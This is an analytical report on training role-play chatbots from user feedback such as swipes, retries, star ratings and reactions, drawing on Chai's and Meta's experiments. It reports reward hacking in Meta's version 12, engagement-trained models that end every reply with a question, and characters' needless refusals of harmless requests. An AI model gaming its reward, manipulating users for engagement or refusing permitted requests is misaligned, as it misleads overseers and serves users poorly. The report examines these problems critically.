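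- σ is the logistic function and log the natural logarithm, as before.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that there is no separate penalty for drift because the loss already includes one through the reference model.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for C over A is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training makes C twice as likely and A half as likely. The quantity inside σ becomes 0.69, the probability rises to two-thirds and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss would be the same if C had become half as likely and A an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the kept reply less likely.

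Discarded replies suit DPO because the method needs a losing reply to the same conversation as the winning one, and an ordinary chat log doesn't contain one. Rafailov and colleagues' procedure starts by sampling replies from the reference model and asking people which they prefer. In a character chat app, both steps happen whenever somebody swipes. The losing replies also come from the model itself, so training acts on habits it actually has.

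If the replies came from an older model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred replies to make a suitable reference model.

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any opening that two replies share cancels out of the loss. If A and C both begin "Maren looks up from the lamp", the loss depends only on the probabilities of the words that follow. A SillyTavern user creates this kind of pair by keeping the first few words of a reply and regenerating the rest.

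After the replies diverge, however, DPO treats the rest of the discarded one as a single unit. The user may have rejected A only because three paragraphs was too long, but training on that pair also makes its description of the sea less likely. The chat model can learn that length was the problem only if other pairs include a short reply about the sea that a user kept.

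## What does a user's choice among replies reveal?

Training on swipes treats the kept reply as better than the discarded ones. This is often correct, since few people deliberately continue a story from the version they like less. But people also reroll replies they like and continue from ones they don't like.

### Why people reroll

The best evidence comes from studies of what role-players complain about and enjoy. These studies did not examine reroll logs, so they show what annoys people but not how often it leads them to reroll.

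Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group chat service, where 4,172 users had introduced themselves. Young users complained about characters who acted out of character, such as wheelchair users who walked, blind characters who could see, and people who turned jealous although nothing in their description suggested it. Characters also forgot important parts of the plot.

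Other complaints concern the direction of the story. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts. In one, a user wanted a character to fall in love slowly but got a marriage proposal after a single compliment. More users complained of too little sexual content than of too much, so two people might reroll the same reply for opposite reasons. Some posts described Character.AI's content filter stopping a reply halfway through, and others described characters who had become passive. Users probably also reroll replies that are too short or repeat earlier ones.

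Users sometimes reroll a reply that has nothing wrong with it. One of the Discord users liked provoking characters because it was "fun seeing their different replies". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which examined 334 Reddit entries, quotes people who could not stop trying new story ideas and "what if" questions. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes "story cyclers", who request one story after another with similar themes and characters. These people mostly changed their prompts, but the same curiosity could lead someone to press reroll.

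Users can also reroll to steer the plot. If Maren the lighthouse keeper has a secret, a user might discard five good replies to get one in which she confesses it. Those rerolls show what the user wanted to happen in the story, but almost nothing about the quality of the discarded replies.

Even when users type out what they want, much of it is personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model sort the criticism in ordinary chatbot conversations. The model classified 47.9% of the criticism as something that should apply to everyone who made the same request. The rest was specific to the user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The share that applies to everyone is probably lower in role-play, where more depends on taste.

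### Stopping at the first acceptable reply

A user who gets a good enough reply usually has no reason to generate another. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing". Keeping a reply shows that it met the user's threshold, but not how it ranks against the other replies the model could have written.

Suppose a user could score replies from 0 to 100, the model's replies were spread evenly over that range, and the user kept the first one to score at least 60. The user would see an average of 2.5 replies per message, and the kept replies would average 80. Every kept reply would score higher than the ones discarded before it, so all the preference pairs would be correct.

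Pairs of kept and rejected replies would not show how good the kept reply was. A barely acceptable reply and an excellent one look the same in the log if the user keeps them. The log would also never contain a comparison between two acceptable replies, because the user stops at the first one and doesn't find out whether the next would have been better. A model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid bad replies but would get little direct evidence about what makes a good reply excellent.

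Rerolling out of curiosity produces useful comparisons. A user who rerolls a reply of quality 70 just to see what else comes up, gets a 95 and continues from it has compared two good replies. The comparison is also useful if the second reply is a 65 and the user swipes back to the first.

A user's threshold may also drop after several disappointing replies, or when few free swipes remain. Suppose it starts at 60 and drops by 15 with each reroll. The user rejects a 55, then a 40, and then accepts a 35. The kept reply is the worst of the three, so both preference pairs are wrong. The user could swipe back to the 55, but might not remember it or bother.

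Later replies have an advantage because users' standards fall as they swipe. If the app draws every reply from the same model with the same settings, this advantage should even out over many chats, because no kind of reply is more likely to come late. It would not even out if the app generated several replies at once and showed them from highest to lowest reward-model score, because the lowest-scoring replies would always appear when users were least demanding.

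### Bad replies that users accept

Many users respond to a bad reply by correcting it in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* by having a language model classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again with added detail or criticism. In 4.8%, the user simply repeated the request, which is the closest equivalent to a reroll. Only 1.3% contained praise.

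People in this collection were therefore more than five times as likely to explain what they wanted as to ask again in the same words. A swipe takes less effort than retyping a request, so the ratio is probably different in character chat apps. But a user can also correct Maren within the story, by having the traveller remind her that the ferry leaves at nine. A developer who looked only at rerolls would then count her mistaken reply as a success.

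People may also stay despite faults, or not mind them. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024), a study of role-playing chatbots, found that retention was higher where consecutive replies often repeated the same meaning. Whether replies matched the facts of the character's background made no significant difference. The Discord users complained about such mismatches, but people who post complaints may care more about them than most. The link with repetition doesn't prove that users enjoy it, since devoted users might return whatever the replies were like.

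### How many labels would be wrong?

An invented example shows how these mistakes add up. Suppose an app shows 1,000 first replies. Users dislike 250 of them and reroll 200 of those. They like the other 750 but reroll 75 of them out of curiosity.

| | Rerolled | Not rerolled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Liked | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

A developer who treats every reroll as a dislike gets 75 of the 275 rerolled replies wrong, or 27%. Treating every reply that wasn't rerolled as liked is more accurate, with 50 errors in 725, or 7%. Only a tenth of the liked replies were rerolled, but liked replies account for over a quarter of the rerolls because there were three times as many of them as disliked ones.

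If the developer knew the 80% and 10% figures, perhaps from asking a sample of users why they had rerolled, they could easily calculate the true share of disliked replies. Every reply has at least a 10% chance of being rerolled, and a user's dislike adds 70 percentage points. The observed reroll rate of 27.5% therefore implies that users disliked (27.5 − 10) / 70, or 25%, of the replies. This calculation corrects the total but doesn't identify which 75 labels are wrong.

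### Which errors average out?

Suppose users dislike 20% of cliffhangers and 30% of quiet scenes. If they reroll 80% of the replies they dislike and 10% of the rest out of curiosity, they reroll 24% of the cliffhangers and 31% of the quiet scenes. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but cliffhangers are still rerolled less often. With only 100 replies of each kind, quiet scenes would have the lower reroll rate by chance about 13% of the time. With 10,000 of each, that would almost never happen. Curiosity that affects all replies equally weakens the signal, but more data makes up for it.

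Now suppose cliffhangers make people especially curious, so that users reroll 30% of the ones they like. The reroll rate for cliffhangers rises to 40%, while the rate for quiet scenes stays at 31%. A classifier trained on these labels would rank quiet scenes higher, although users like cliffhangers more. Collecting a million more replies would make the estimated reroll rates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

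Preference pairs reduce this problem when the scene makes the user curious, because both replies share that scene. They help less when only one reply ends on a cliffhanger. A curious user might reroll the cliffhanger, find the second reply equally good and continue from there without swiping back.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 replies from WildChat, labelled by how satisfied the user's next message sounded. Some users had complained when the chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, which made good refusals look like bad replies. The researchers corrected about 572 of these labels, or 0.3% of the data. The smaller model's score then rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on a test of whether it preferred a refusal when the request called for one.

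The correction also lowered the model's score on harmless requests, where it should have preferred the helpful reply, from 97.0% to 72.0%. So a few hundred labels that were all wrong in the same direction had a large effect, and correcting them moved the model some way towards the opposite mistake. Nie and colleagues also found consistent biases in the reactions of Meta's users. On a character chat app, rerolls of filtered replies could cause a similar problem by teaching a model to avoid caution or whatever text came just before the filter stopped the reply.

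### Whose choices fill the data?

A small group of heavy users can supply much of the data. If 2% of users each send forty times as many messages as any other user, they produce 45% of all messages. If they also reroll more often per message, their share of the preference pairs is even larger. Collecting more data in the same way does not change these proportions.

Kieserman and colleagues saw screenshots from people whose phones recorded more than 19 hours of Character.AI use in a day. Many who described themselves as addicted wanted to cut down. Their choices among replies may still be sincere, but a developer who used them as preference data would be tuning the app to the tastes of people who wish they used it less.

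Heavy users may also differ in age from other users. Half of the people who introduced themselves on the Discord server were between 13 and 17, and 17% were known to be adults, though a third gave no age. Blake and colleagues regard this group as the app's most engaged users. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, so a model trained on records from before then would partly reflect the tastes of people who can no longer use those chats.

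A developer can limit the number of replies taken from each person. Jin and colleagues compared training data from 1,268 people with the same amount from 10, and the data from the larger group produced a better model. Peng and colleagues got the same result when they increased the number of users tenfold without adding data. Both studies used general chatbot conversations, so part of the benefit might come from the wider range of topics that more users bring.

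### What happens when researchers train on natural feedback?

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) took 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public chatbot that Meta ran for research, and labelled each by what the user did next, such as answering at all, answering in at least 20 words, or answering joyfully. They trained a classifier on each of these signals and used it to choose the best of 20 candidate replies (best-of-N sampling). Paid judges then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones.

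Replies chosen to get a long answer won 12 percentage points more often than they lost, and those chosen to get a joyful answer won 9.5 points more often. Replies chosen simply to get an answer did no better than ordinary ones and were more often controversial (24.5% against 17%), perhaps because people answer when provoked. A reply that a user answers is therefore not necessarily a good one.

Later studies differ on how useful natural feedback is. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised a chatbot for breaking its safety rules, so rewarding praise could make a model less safe. They also trained two small models using only whether feedback was positive or negative, which is roughly the information in a swipe. On a test of long, complex questions, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the conversations. The second model's score stayed level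 with one source and rose with the other. However, their method did not use pairs of replies to the same message, so it lacked the main advantage of swipes.

Jin and colleagues got much better results by having a model rewrite unsatisfactory replies according to the user's criticism, then training on each original and its rewrite as a preference pair. With another language model as judge, training raised their model's win rate against ChatGPT's original replies from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on rewrites that ignored the criticism still raised it to 46.3%, so the criticism accounted for less than a third of the gain.

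Most of the method's improvement came from filtering out poor examples. With the filter, results improved by 23.4 points on the test based on real users' conversations and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. The filter used existing reward models to decide which examples to discard, so the trained model partly learned the reward models' preferences rather than the users'.

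Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is useful and that automated judges miss the improvement. They asked two models to revise replies that users had criticised, with and without showing them the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the criticism and 26% without it. When only the revision made with the criticism fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

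A language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human. Agreement was high on replies into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors, so the evidence from those is stronger. On those replies, telling a model only that its reply had something wrong raised the success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 59.5% for the smaller one. A reroll carries about that much information. Explaining how to fix the error helped considerably more, but people who swipe don't provide an explanation. The study tested revision, not training, so it can't show how much a model would learn from millions of such signals.

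Other behaviour might make a swipe easier to interpret. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that reward models given only the text predicted people's choices with about 55% accuracy, whatever their size. The replies came from widely used models and seldom contained obvious errors, which made the choices hard to predict. Mouse movements and gaze were more informative. A phone app is unlikely to track gaze, but it can measure how long a reply stays on the screen. Maren's user spent four seconds on reply B before rerolling, which suggests that something near the beginning put them off.

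## What happened when Chai trained on retries and star ratings?

The studies of natural feedback by Pang, Jin and others used conversations with general chatbots. Chai Research ran a similar experiment in its character chat app and judged the results by how users behaved. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues, a team that included Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, trained reward models on three signals: whether the user kept writing, whether they pressed retry (Chai's word for a reroll), and how many stars they gave. The reward model trained on retries improved user retention after a month more than the one that lengthened conversations most.

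### The experiment

The chatbot was GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters. The team used a version fine-tuned on novels and other literature, because training on standard conversational data had made the replies bland. The reward models were mostly versions of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI. The smallest had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size.

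The app used best-of-N sampling, so users' feedback trained only the reward model. For each message, the app generated four replies, showed the user the one the reward model scored highest, and discarded the other three.

The team randomly assigned users to the same chatbot with or without a reward model. It followed both groups for twelve hours, or longer if either group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. The paper reports results as percentage changes from the group without a reward model, because Chai's users changed over the year and absolute figures from different tests would not be comparable.

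The main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation. A few extremely long conversations make this average hard to estimate. Of the 531,044 Chai conversations on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues compared the long conversations to a power law, in which the share of conversations with n messages is proportional to 1/n^1.8. Such a distribution has no finite average, so a few very long conversations could keep raising the measured average however much data Chai collected. The team therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

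The cut-off makes the measure steadier, but if better replies turn a chat of 90 messages into one of 110, that chat drops out of the calculation and the average falls. The measure also leaves out Chai's longest conversations, where a user's attachment to a character is probably strongest.

### Predicting whether the user keeps writing

The team's simplest label depended on where a conversation stopped. A reply got 1 if the user answered it and 0 if it was the last in the conversation. In other versions, the last two, four or eight replies got 0, on the theory that a user may lose interest some time before leaving. Giving 0 to the last two replies worked best.

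With these labels, the final replies in every conversation get 0, whatever the user's reason for stopping. If the user chatting to Maren the lighthouse keeper stops at two in the morning to go to bed, Maren's last reply gets 0, even if it was the best of the night.

The labels still contained a lot of information about what keeps people writing. The team trained GPT-2 small as a reward model on datasets ranging from 62,000 to 24 million replies. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and with all 24 million replies, conversations were about 50% longer. About 14 of those 50 points came from letting the model read the last 256 tokens of the conversation instead of the last three exchanges, rather than from more data.

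With 12 million training examples, last-reply labels lengthened conversations by 50.9% (±1.7) and retry labels by 20.6% (±1.5). Irvine and colleagues were not surprised by the gap. Whether the user will keep writing is almost exactly what the test measures, and retries are less closely related to it. The gain from retry labels kept growing as the team added data, from 8.6% with 1.5 million examples to 16.0% with 6 million.

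Larger reward models helped less than more data did. Ten times as many parameters added about 5 points, and the largest version of GPT-2 did no better than the second largest. Generating sixteen replies to choose from instead of four made conversations 13.6% longer. But when the team added an artificial delay, conversations became 3.0% shorter with a one-second delay and 6.1% shorter with two seconds. Because generating more replies takes more time and computing power, Chai kept to four for the rest of the experiments.

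The team also tried a reward model with a second chatbot, Pygmalion, which was GPT-J with different fine-tuning. Conversations with Pygmalion alone were 16.4% longer than those with the original chatbot. Adding the reward model to the original chatbot made conversations 36.9% longer, and adding it to Pygmalion made them 54.3% longer than the original's, close to the sum of the separate gains. The reward model was therefore useful beyond the chatbot the team had been testing it on, though both chatbots were based on GPT-J.

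In a test run shortly before the one that produced the 36.9% figure, the same reward model lengthened the same chatbot's conversations by 28.0% (±1.3). The two results are much further apart than their margins of error would suggest. Those margins cover chance differences between groups within one test, but not differences in who was using the app, or when.

### The 30-day test

Retention takes a month to measure, so the team tested it less often. The team assigned new users to four groups. One had no reward model. The others each had a GPT-2 small model trained to predict a different event: that the conversation would continue, that the user would not press retry, or that both would happen. The table shows the changes from the group with no reward model.

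| Event the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 1,000 out of 10,000 new users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, there would be 1,121 with the first model, 1,247 with the second and 1,303 with the third. The paper doesn't give the actual share of users who stayed.

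The paper also doesn't define the margins. If they are standard errors, which are the usual measure of chance variation, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 12.1% and 24.7% no more than about one time in twenty. That would be fairly good evidence that retry labels improved retention more than continuation labels did. The gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be luck, so there is little evidence that using both kinds of label worked better than using retry labels alone.

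The gains in length were much smaller than in the twelve-hour tests, where the same two kinds of label had produced gains of 50.9% and 20.6%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Part of the effect may have worn off over the month, or new users may have responded less than the mix of new and existing users in the shorter tests.

The retention gains grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of days over the month. Irvine and colleagues took this to mean that users leave at an exponential rate and that a reward model slows the decay. Their result fits a power law better. If fractions e^(−at) and e^(−bt) of two groups remained after t days, the ratio of the second to the first would be e^((a−b)t), which grows faster and faster. If the fractions were t^(−a) and t^(−b), the ratio would be t^(a−b). For small differences this is roughly 1 + (a − b) log t, which matches the linear growth the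 team found. The ratio would then increase about as much between day 30 and day 300 as between day 3 and day 30.

### Why did retry labels do more for return visits than for length?

The retry rate fell by about 8% in all three groups, so the model trained to prevent retries prevented no more of them than the model trained to keep people writing. That makes it less likely that users came back because the retry model gave them fewer bad replies and better chats.

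That doesn't quite rule out the explanation, because the team calculated the retry rate over the whole month from whoever was still using the app. If the retry model kept some fussy users who would otherwise have left in the first week, their continued retries would have pushed that group's retry rate back up. If they also tended to have short chats, they would have lowered its average conversation length. The paper doesn't break down the results by type of user, so we can't check.

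Another explanation is that continuation labels reward replies that are hard to leave unanswered, whether or not they are good. Maren could end every reply by asking the traveller a question. The user would probably answer, making the conversation longer, but the questions might be tiresome by the following week. Maren could also avoid saying goodnight. Users seldom write much after a goodnight, so a reward model trained on last replies would learn to score goodnights low and favour replies that continue the scene.

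Chai seems to have run into the problem with questions. A summary of *Blurring Reality*, a 2025 MLST podcast episode that Chai sponsored, describes an AI that began to end every message with a question after it was trained to maximise engagement. The account is second-hand and doesn't identify the training signals, but rewarding a model for getting an answer would be expected to have this effect. It also fits Pang and colleagues' result with BlenderBot, where replies chosen only because they were likely to get an answer were no better than ordinary ones.

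When users retry, they are judging one particular reply, which may be why retries are more informative about quality. They are also interested enough to ask for another version, whereas a bored user closes the app. A reward model trained on retries may therefore learn the standards of people who already like the app and are likely to return if it meets them.

All of these explanations could be partly right. The team ran the 30-day comparison only once and published no examples of the replies each reward model preferred. Such examples would have shown whether the continuation model favoured questions.

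The result also casts doubt on how Chai chose which models to test for retention. Chai treated conversation length as a quick substitute for retention, and normally ran a retention test on a reward model only if it had beaten the previous best model on length. The retry model would have failed that requirement, but the team tested it anyway to find out whether retry labels improved retention in a way that length didn't capture. In that test, the model with the largest gain in length had the smallest gain in retention.

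### Star ratings

Chai's users gave four stars in 84.3% of ratings, three in 10.8%, two in 3.1% and one in 1.6%. The team trained a reward model for each of three thresholds.

| Reply counts as good if it gets | Change in conversation length |
|---|---|
| Two stars or more | +8.7% (±2.5) |
| Three stars or more | +9.8% (±2.6) |
| Four stars | +1.2% (±2.5) |

The results for two and three stars are too close to tell apart, and the result for four stars is compatible with no effect. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding one-star and two-star replies matters more than seeking four-star ones.

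The four-star threshold also counts three-star replies as bad. They made up about 70% of the replies labelled bad, though many of the people who gave three stars were presumably content. The difference between three stars and four may depend more on the person's generosity than on the reply. A one-star rating is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, because the person could have ignored the request to rate.

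But low ratings are scarce. Chai Research reported on its blog that its models wrote over 70 million replies a day, and that users retried about 20% of them and rated about 1%, or about 14 million retries and 700,000 ratings. If the ratings followed the distribution in the paper, about 33,000 of them would have been one or two stars, and Chai would have collected more than 400 retries for each one.

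This makes it hard to say whether stars are a worse signal than retries or just a rarer one, particularly as the paper doesn't give the number of ratings used to train the three models based on stars. It also reports no retention results for them. Judged on length alone, the retry model in the 30-day test would have looked worse than two of the star models, but it raised retention by a quarter.

### Gaps in the paper

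Irvine and colleagues published the paper with parts unfinished. It has the placeholder "X%" for both the benefit of labelling the last two replies instead of one and the margin of error for sampling sixteen replies. They also left in a note, in bold type, to add a line on why GPT-2 beat RoBERTa, another language model they had tried. The paragraph that introduces the retry results stops mid-sentence, and the table of those results appears twice. Its caption names GPT-2 large, but so does the caption of an earlier table in which the only GPT-2 model is the small one. It is therefore unclear which size produced the comparison between 50.9% and 20.6%.

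The formula for last-reply labels also has a mistake that puts one reply in both the good group and the bad group, but the surrounding text makes the intended rule clear. The abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest increase in the text and tables is 54.3%, and part of that came from switching to Pygmalion.

These faults don't affect the 30-day results, which are the same in the text and the table, but they make the paper a less reliable guide for anyone trying to repeat the work. The team said it was releasing the anonymised conversations and labels, which would let others train similar reward models, but only Chai could repeat the live tests.

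Irvine and colleagues also didn't measure users' wellbeing. They assumed that people who find replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often, and they used both behaviours as evidence of enjoyment. They didn't ask users whether they had enjoyed their conversations, or record any effect on sleep, mood or loneliness.

### From choosing replies to training the chatbot

In its blog post about the experiments, Chai Research described a larger dataset of 170 million examples from different dates and chatbots. Chai labelled replies by whether the user retried them, whether the user edited them, and whether the conversation ended there. Users edited about 3% of replies, or 2.1 million a day.

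Chai treated an edit as a sign of serious frustration, because people usually rewrote a reply only after several retries had failed. But some edits must have been small improvements to replies that users liked. Chai also stored each edit as a yes-or-no label, which records that something was wrong but not how the user fixed it. If a user changes "Maren laughs" to "Maren looks away", the two versions form a preference pair, with the user's version as the better reply.

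Chai tried training a separate reward model for each signal and adding up their scores. This worked no better than training one model on a combined label and was harder to run, so the company chose the single model. The combination from the paper, retries and ends of conversations, did best for retention. Chai then planned to use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce, in one attempt, replies as good as those Chai had been selecting from several.

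According to *Chai AI*, a company profile by ContentEngine, Chai was claiming by February 2024 that models it had trained on "curated user feedbacks" improved engagement by 68% over OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The profile doesn't define engagement or describe the comparison.

Beauchamp gave more detail in a January 2025 Latent Space interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. He said Chai had made astounding progress in the second half of 2024 with techniques including DPO, reward models and rejection sampling. He credited faster testing, since user ratings had cut the wait for a result from 30 days to about three hours. The app now generated sixteen replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to show. Chai couldn't display a reply word by word as ChatGPT does, because all sixteen had to be finished before the reward model could choose.

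Beauchamp explained reward models with the example of a model that predicts whether the user will respond, which a developer could train on 50 million messages. He called this a simple model to start with, so Chai's own may have been more sophisticated. But his example uses the continuation label from 2023, which had done the least for retention.

He also described how feedback can mislead. He said that users find it funny when an AI swears, and that he could make any language model 20% funnier by training it to swear. He wondered whether such gains were real improvements in quality or superficial. He still favored relying on human feedback and continuing to make it more robust, since Chai had as much of it as it wanted.

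Chai's 2025 statements contain more about results than methods. Chai Research's *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT* (2025) reports that since January 2024 the app's daily users had risen from 800,000 to 2 million and its average session from 60 to 90 minutes. Better models may have caused some of this. But Beauchamp had told Latent Space that Chai was spending $40,000 a day on advertising, and that its user base had been doubling each year before the advertising began and tripling afterward. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the growth came from training on feedback.

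In a press release carried by WFMJ, an Ohio television station, Chai said its methods steer models with "real human preference signals" and improve retention at day 30. In another release, *CHAI* in the Observer-Reporter, the company announced a 32-billion-parameter model trained for social interaction. Chai doesn't mention retries or stars in either statement.

Chai sponsored a podcast, MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025). An automated summary of it, with the same title and year, reports that Chai trained its reward model for long-term retention and conversation length, and inferred users' preferences from retries, edits and deletions. If the summary is accurate, Chai was still using retries as a training signal two years after the paper. The podcast's description lists "attention hacking" among the subjects that Beauchamp and two of his engineers discussed, but the programme's makers acknowledged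 that some of the material on possible harms had been edited out.

Chai has since moved to reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. In *AI Post Training*, on its news page in November 2026, Chai Research announced a tenfold increase in computing for this training and said that the model kept improving as training continued. Chai used GRPO, which compares a group of replies to the same conversation, and two related algorithms, GSPO and DAPO. The base model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as GPT-J.

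The announcement doesn't specify which signals the reward was based on. Elsewhere on the page, Chai describes the aim of its feedback-trained models as "optimizing for user retention", and Chai Research's *Applied Research* says that "monetization and engagement" rise when the AI gets better.

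## What did Meta find when it modelled user reactions to its AI characters?

Chai trained its reward models on what users did. Meta also wanted people to use its characters more, but Nie and colleagues at Meta found users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward and relied mostly on paid annotators' preferences. They built fifteen versions of the model behind the AI Studio characters between January 2024 and April 2025.

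The team started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. They tested seven versions before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and deployed eight more afterwards, three to six weeks apart. Meta announced in August 2026 that it was moving existing characters to its latest models, so these results apply to the characters as they were in 2024 and 2025.

### Annotators' preferences and users' reactions

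For each new version, the team sampled recent conversations, collected annotators' judgements, retrained the reward models and used them to train the chat model. The team limited each character, however popular, to 3% of the sampled conversations.

Some annotators read a character's description and a finished chat, then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Others chatted with the character themselves and compared two replies at every turn. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. The main reward therefore predicted how engaging annotators would find a reply.

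That signal was noisy too. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed near 59% when the test used one randomly chosen annotator's answer for each pair. The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 did no better than guessing on comparisons annotators made in live chats over the next three months.

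The team used ordinary users' reactions by training a separate classifier for each of the five signals it tested. Regeneration was not one of them, so the results are only indirect evidence about rerolls. The final process used two of the classifiers, one for continuing the chat within ten minutes and one for a thumbs up. A separate group at Meta trained a general assistant directly on love reactions.

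### How Meta measured engagement

Meta compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test, usually giving each version 10% of traffic. It reported two measures:

breadth = the average, over all users in the group, of (days on which the user engaged / days in the test)

depth = total engagement in the group / number of users who engaged at all

Nie and colleagues don't say exactly what counts as engagement, but they mention a user's "total sends" in an appendix. Depth is probably the average number of messages an active user sent during the week.

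Depth can fall even if nobody chats less. Suppose that over seven days, 20 of a group's 100 users each chat on three days and send 50 messages in total. Breadth is 60 out of 700 possible days, or 8.6%, and depth is 50. If a better model then attracts five more of the 100 users, who each chat on one day and send ten messages, breadth rises to 9.3% but depth falls to 42. Conversely, a model that drove casual users away could raise depth, so a gain in depth is more convincing when breadth has risen too.

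### The results of eight A/B tests

The table shows the change in each measure, with approximate 95% margins of error. It also shows how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, on both user conversations and internal test conversations.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, users | Reward-model win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
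| 9 (September) | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

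Six of the eight versions improved both the breadth and depth of engagement, and in four of those (10, 11, 13 and 14) both gains were larger than the margin of error. Version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Nie and colleagues summarise this as seven of eight versions improving engagement, which is true of each measure separately, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

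Version 13's record gain in depth may be partly due to a low starting point. The description of the tests implies that Meta compared it with version 12, which was 2.9% below version 11 in depth. If so, version 13's 19.4% gain would put it about 16% above version 11.

If all the gains had lasted and multiplied together, the eight versions would have raised depth by about 74% and breadth by about 21%. One-week tests can't show whether the gains lasted, since people may chat more for a few days because the replies feel new. Overall engagement grew over the period, though Nie and colleagues acknowledge that new models were not the only cause.

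Much of the improvement came from features that had little to do with users' reactions, such as image generation. In version 9, characters began to make pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only model. Version 10 let them send pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues credit this with most of that version's gain in breadth.

Running reinforcement learning on conversations with the latest model instead of older ones increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Switching the training algorithm from an online form of DPO to GRPO increased breadth by 1.5%.

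Users may also have chatted more because the characters refused fewer harmless requests. The paper's results table gives the rate of needless refusals in users' conversations as 48.8% for version 9 and 14.9% for version 14. Its text instead gives a fall from over 20% to under 5%, so the actual rate is unclear, but both sets of figures show a large drop.

Nie and colleagues report no A/B test of the same model trained with and without users' reactions, so their results show that the whole process increased engagement, but not how much the reactions contributed.

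### The failure of version 12

Before exposing users to a new version, Meta had the old and new versions reply to the same conversations and scored the replies with a reward model. The win rate is the share of conversations in which the new version's reply scored higher, so 50% means no change. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on users' conversations, more than any other version, but only 43.7% on internal ones. In its A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

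Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, or learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. In their account, reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards unusual replies that the reward model scored unreliably. The scores on users' conversations kept rising without the replies getting better, which is an example of reward hacking.

The fall in depth was small, with a margin of error from 0.2% to 5.6%. A stronger sign of trouble is that the version with the highest win rate on users' conversations gained nothing on either measure, while version 13, with a lower win rate of 58.8%, had the largest gain in depth.

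It is harder to tell what version 12 had learned. Nie and colleagues describe aggressive use of emojis that spiked in versions 11 and 12. But their table shows emojis in 15.9% of version 11's replies and 16.7% of version 12's, both lower than version 10's 20.2%. Replies with emojis might have contained more of them, which these percentages wouldn't show.

Nie and colleagues also do not say whether version 12's reward included users' reactions. They cite its failure as a reason to keep those reactions out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reward did include them. If the reward came only from annotators' preferences, the failure illustrates the risk of optimising any reward model too hard, and is not evidence about thumbs up or continued chats in particular.

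### Four biases in users' reactions

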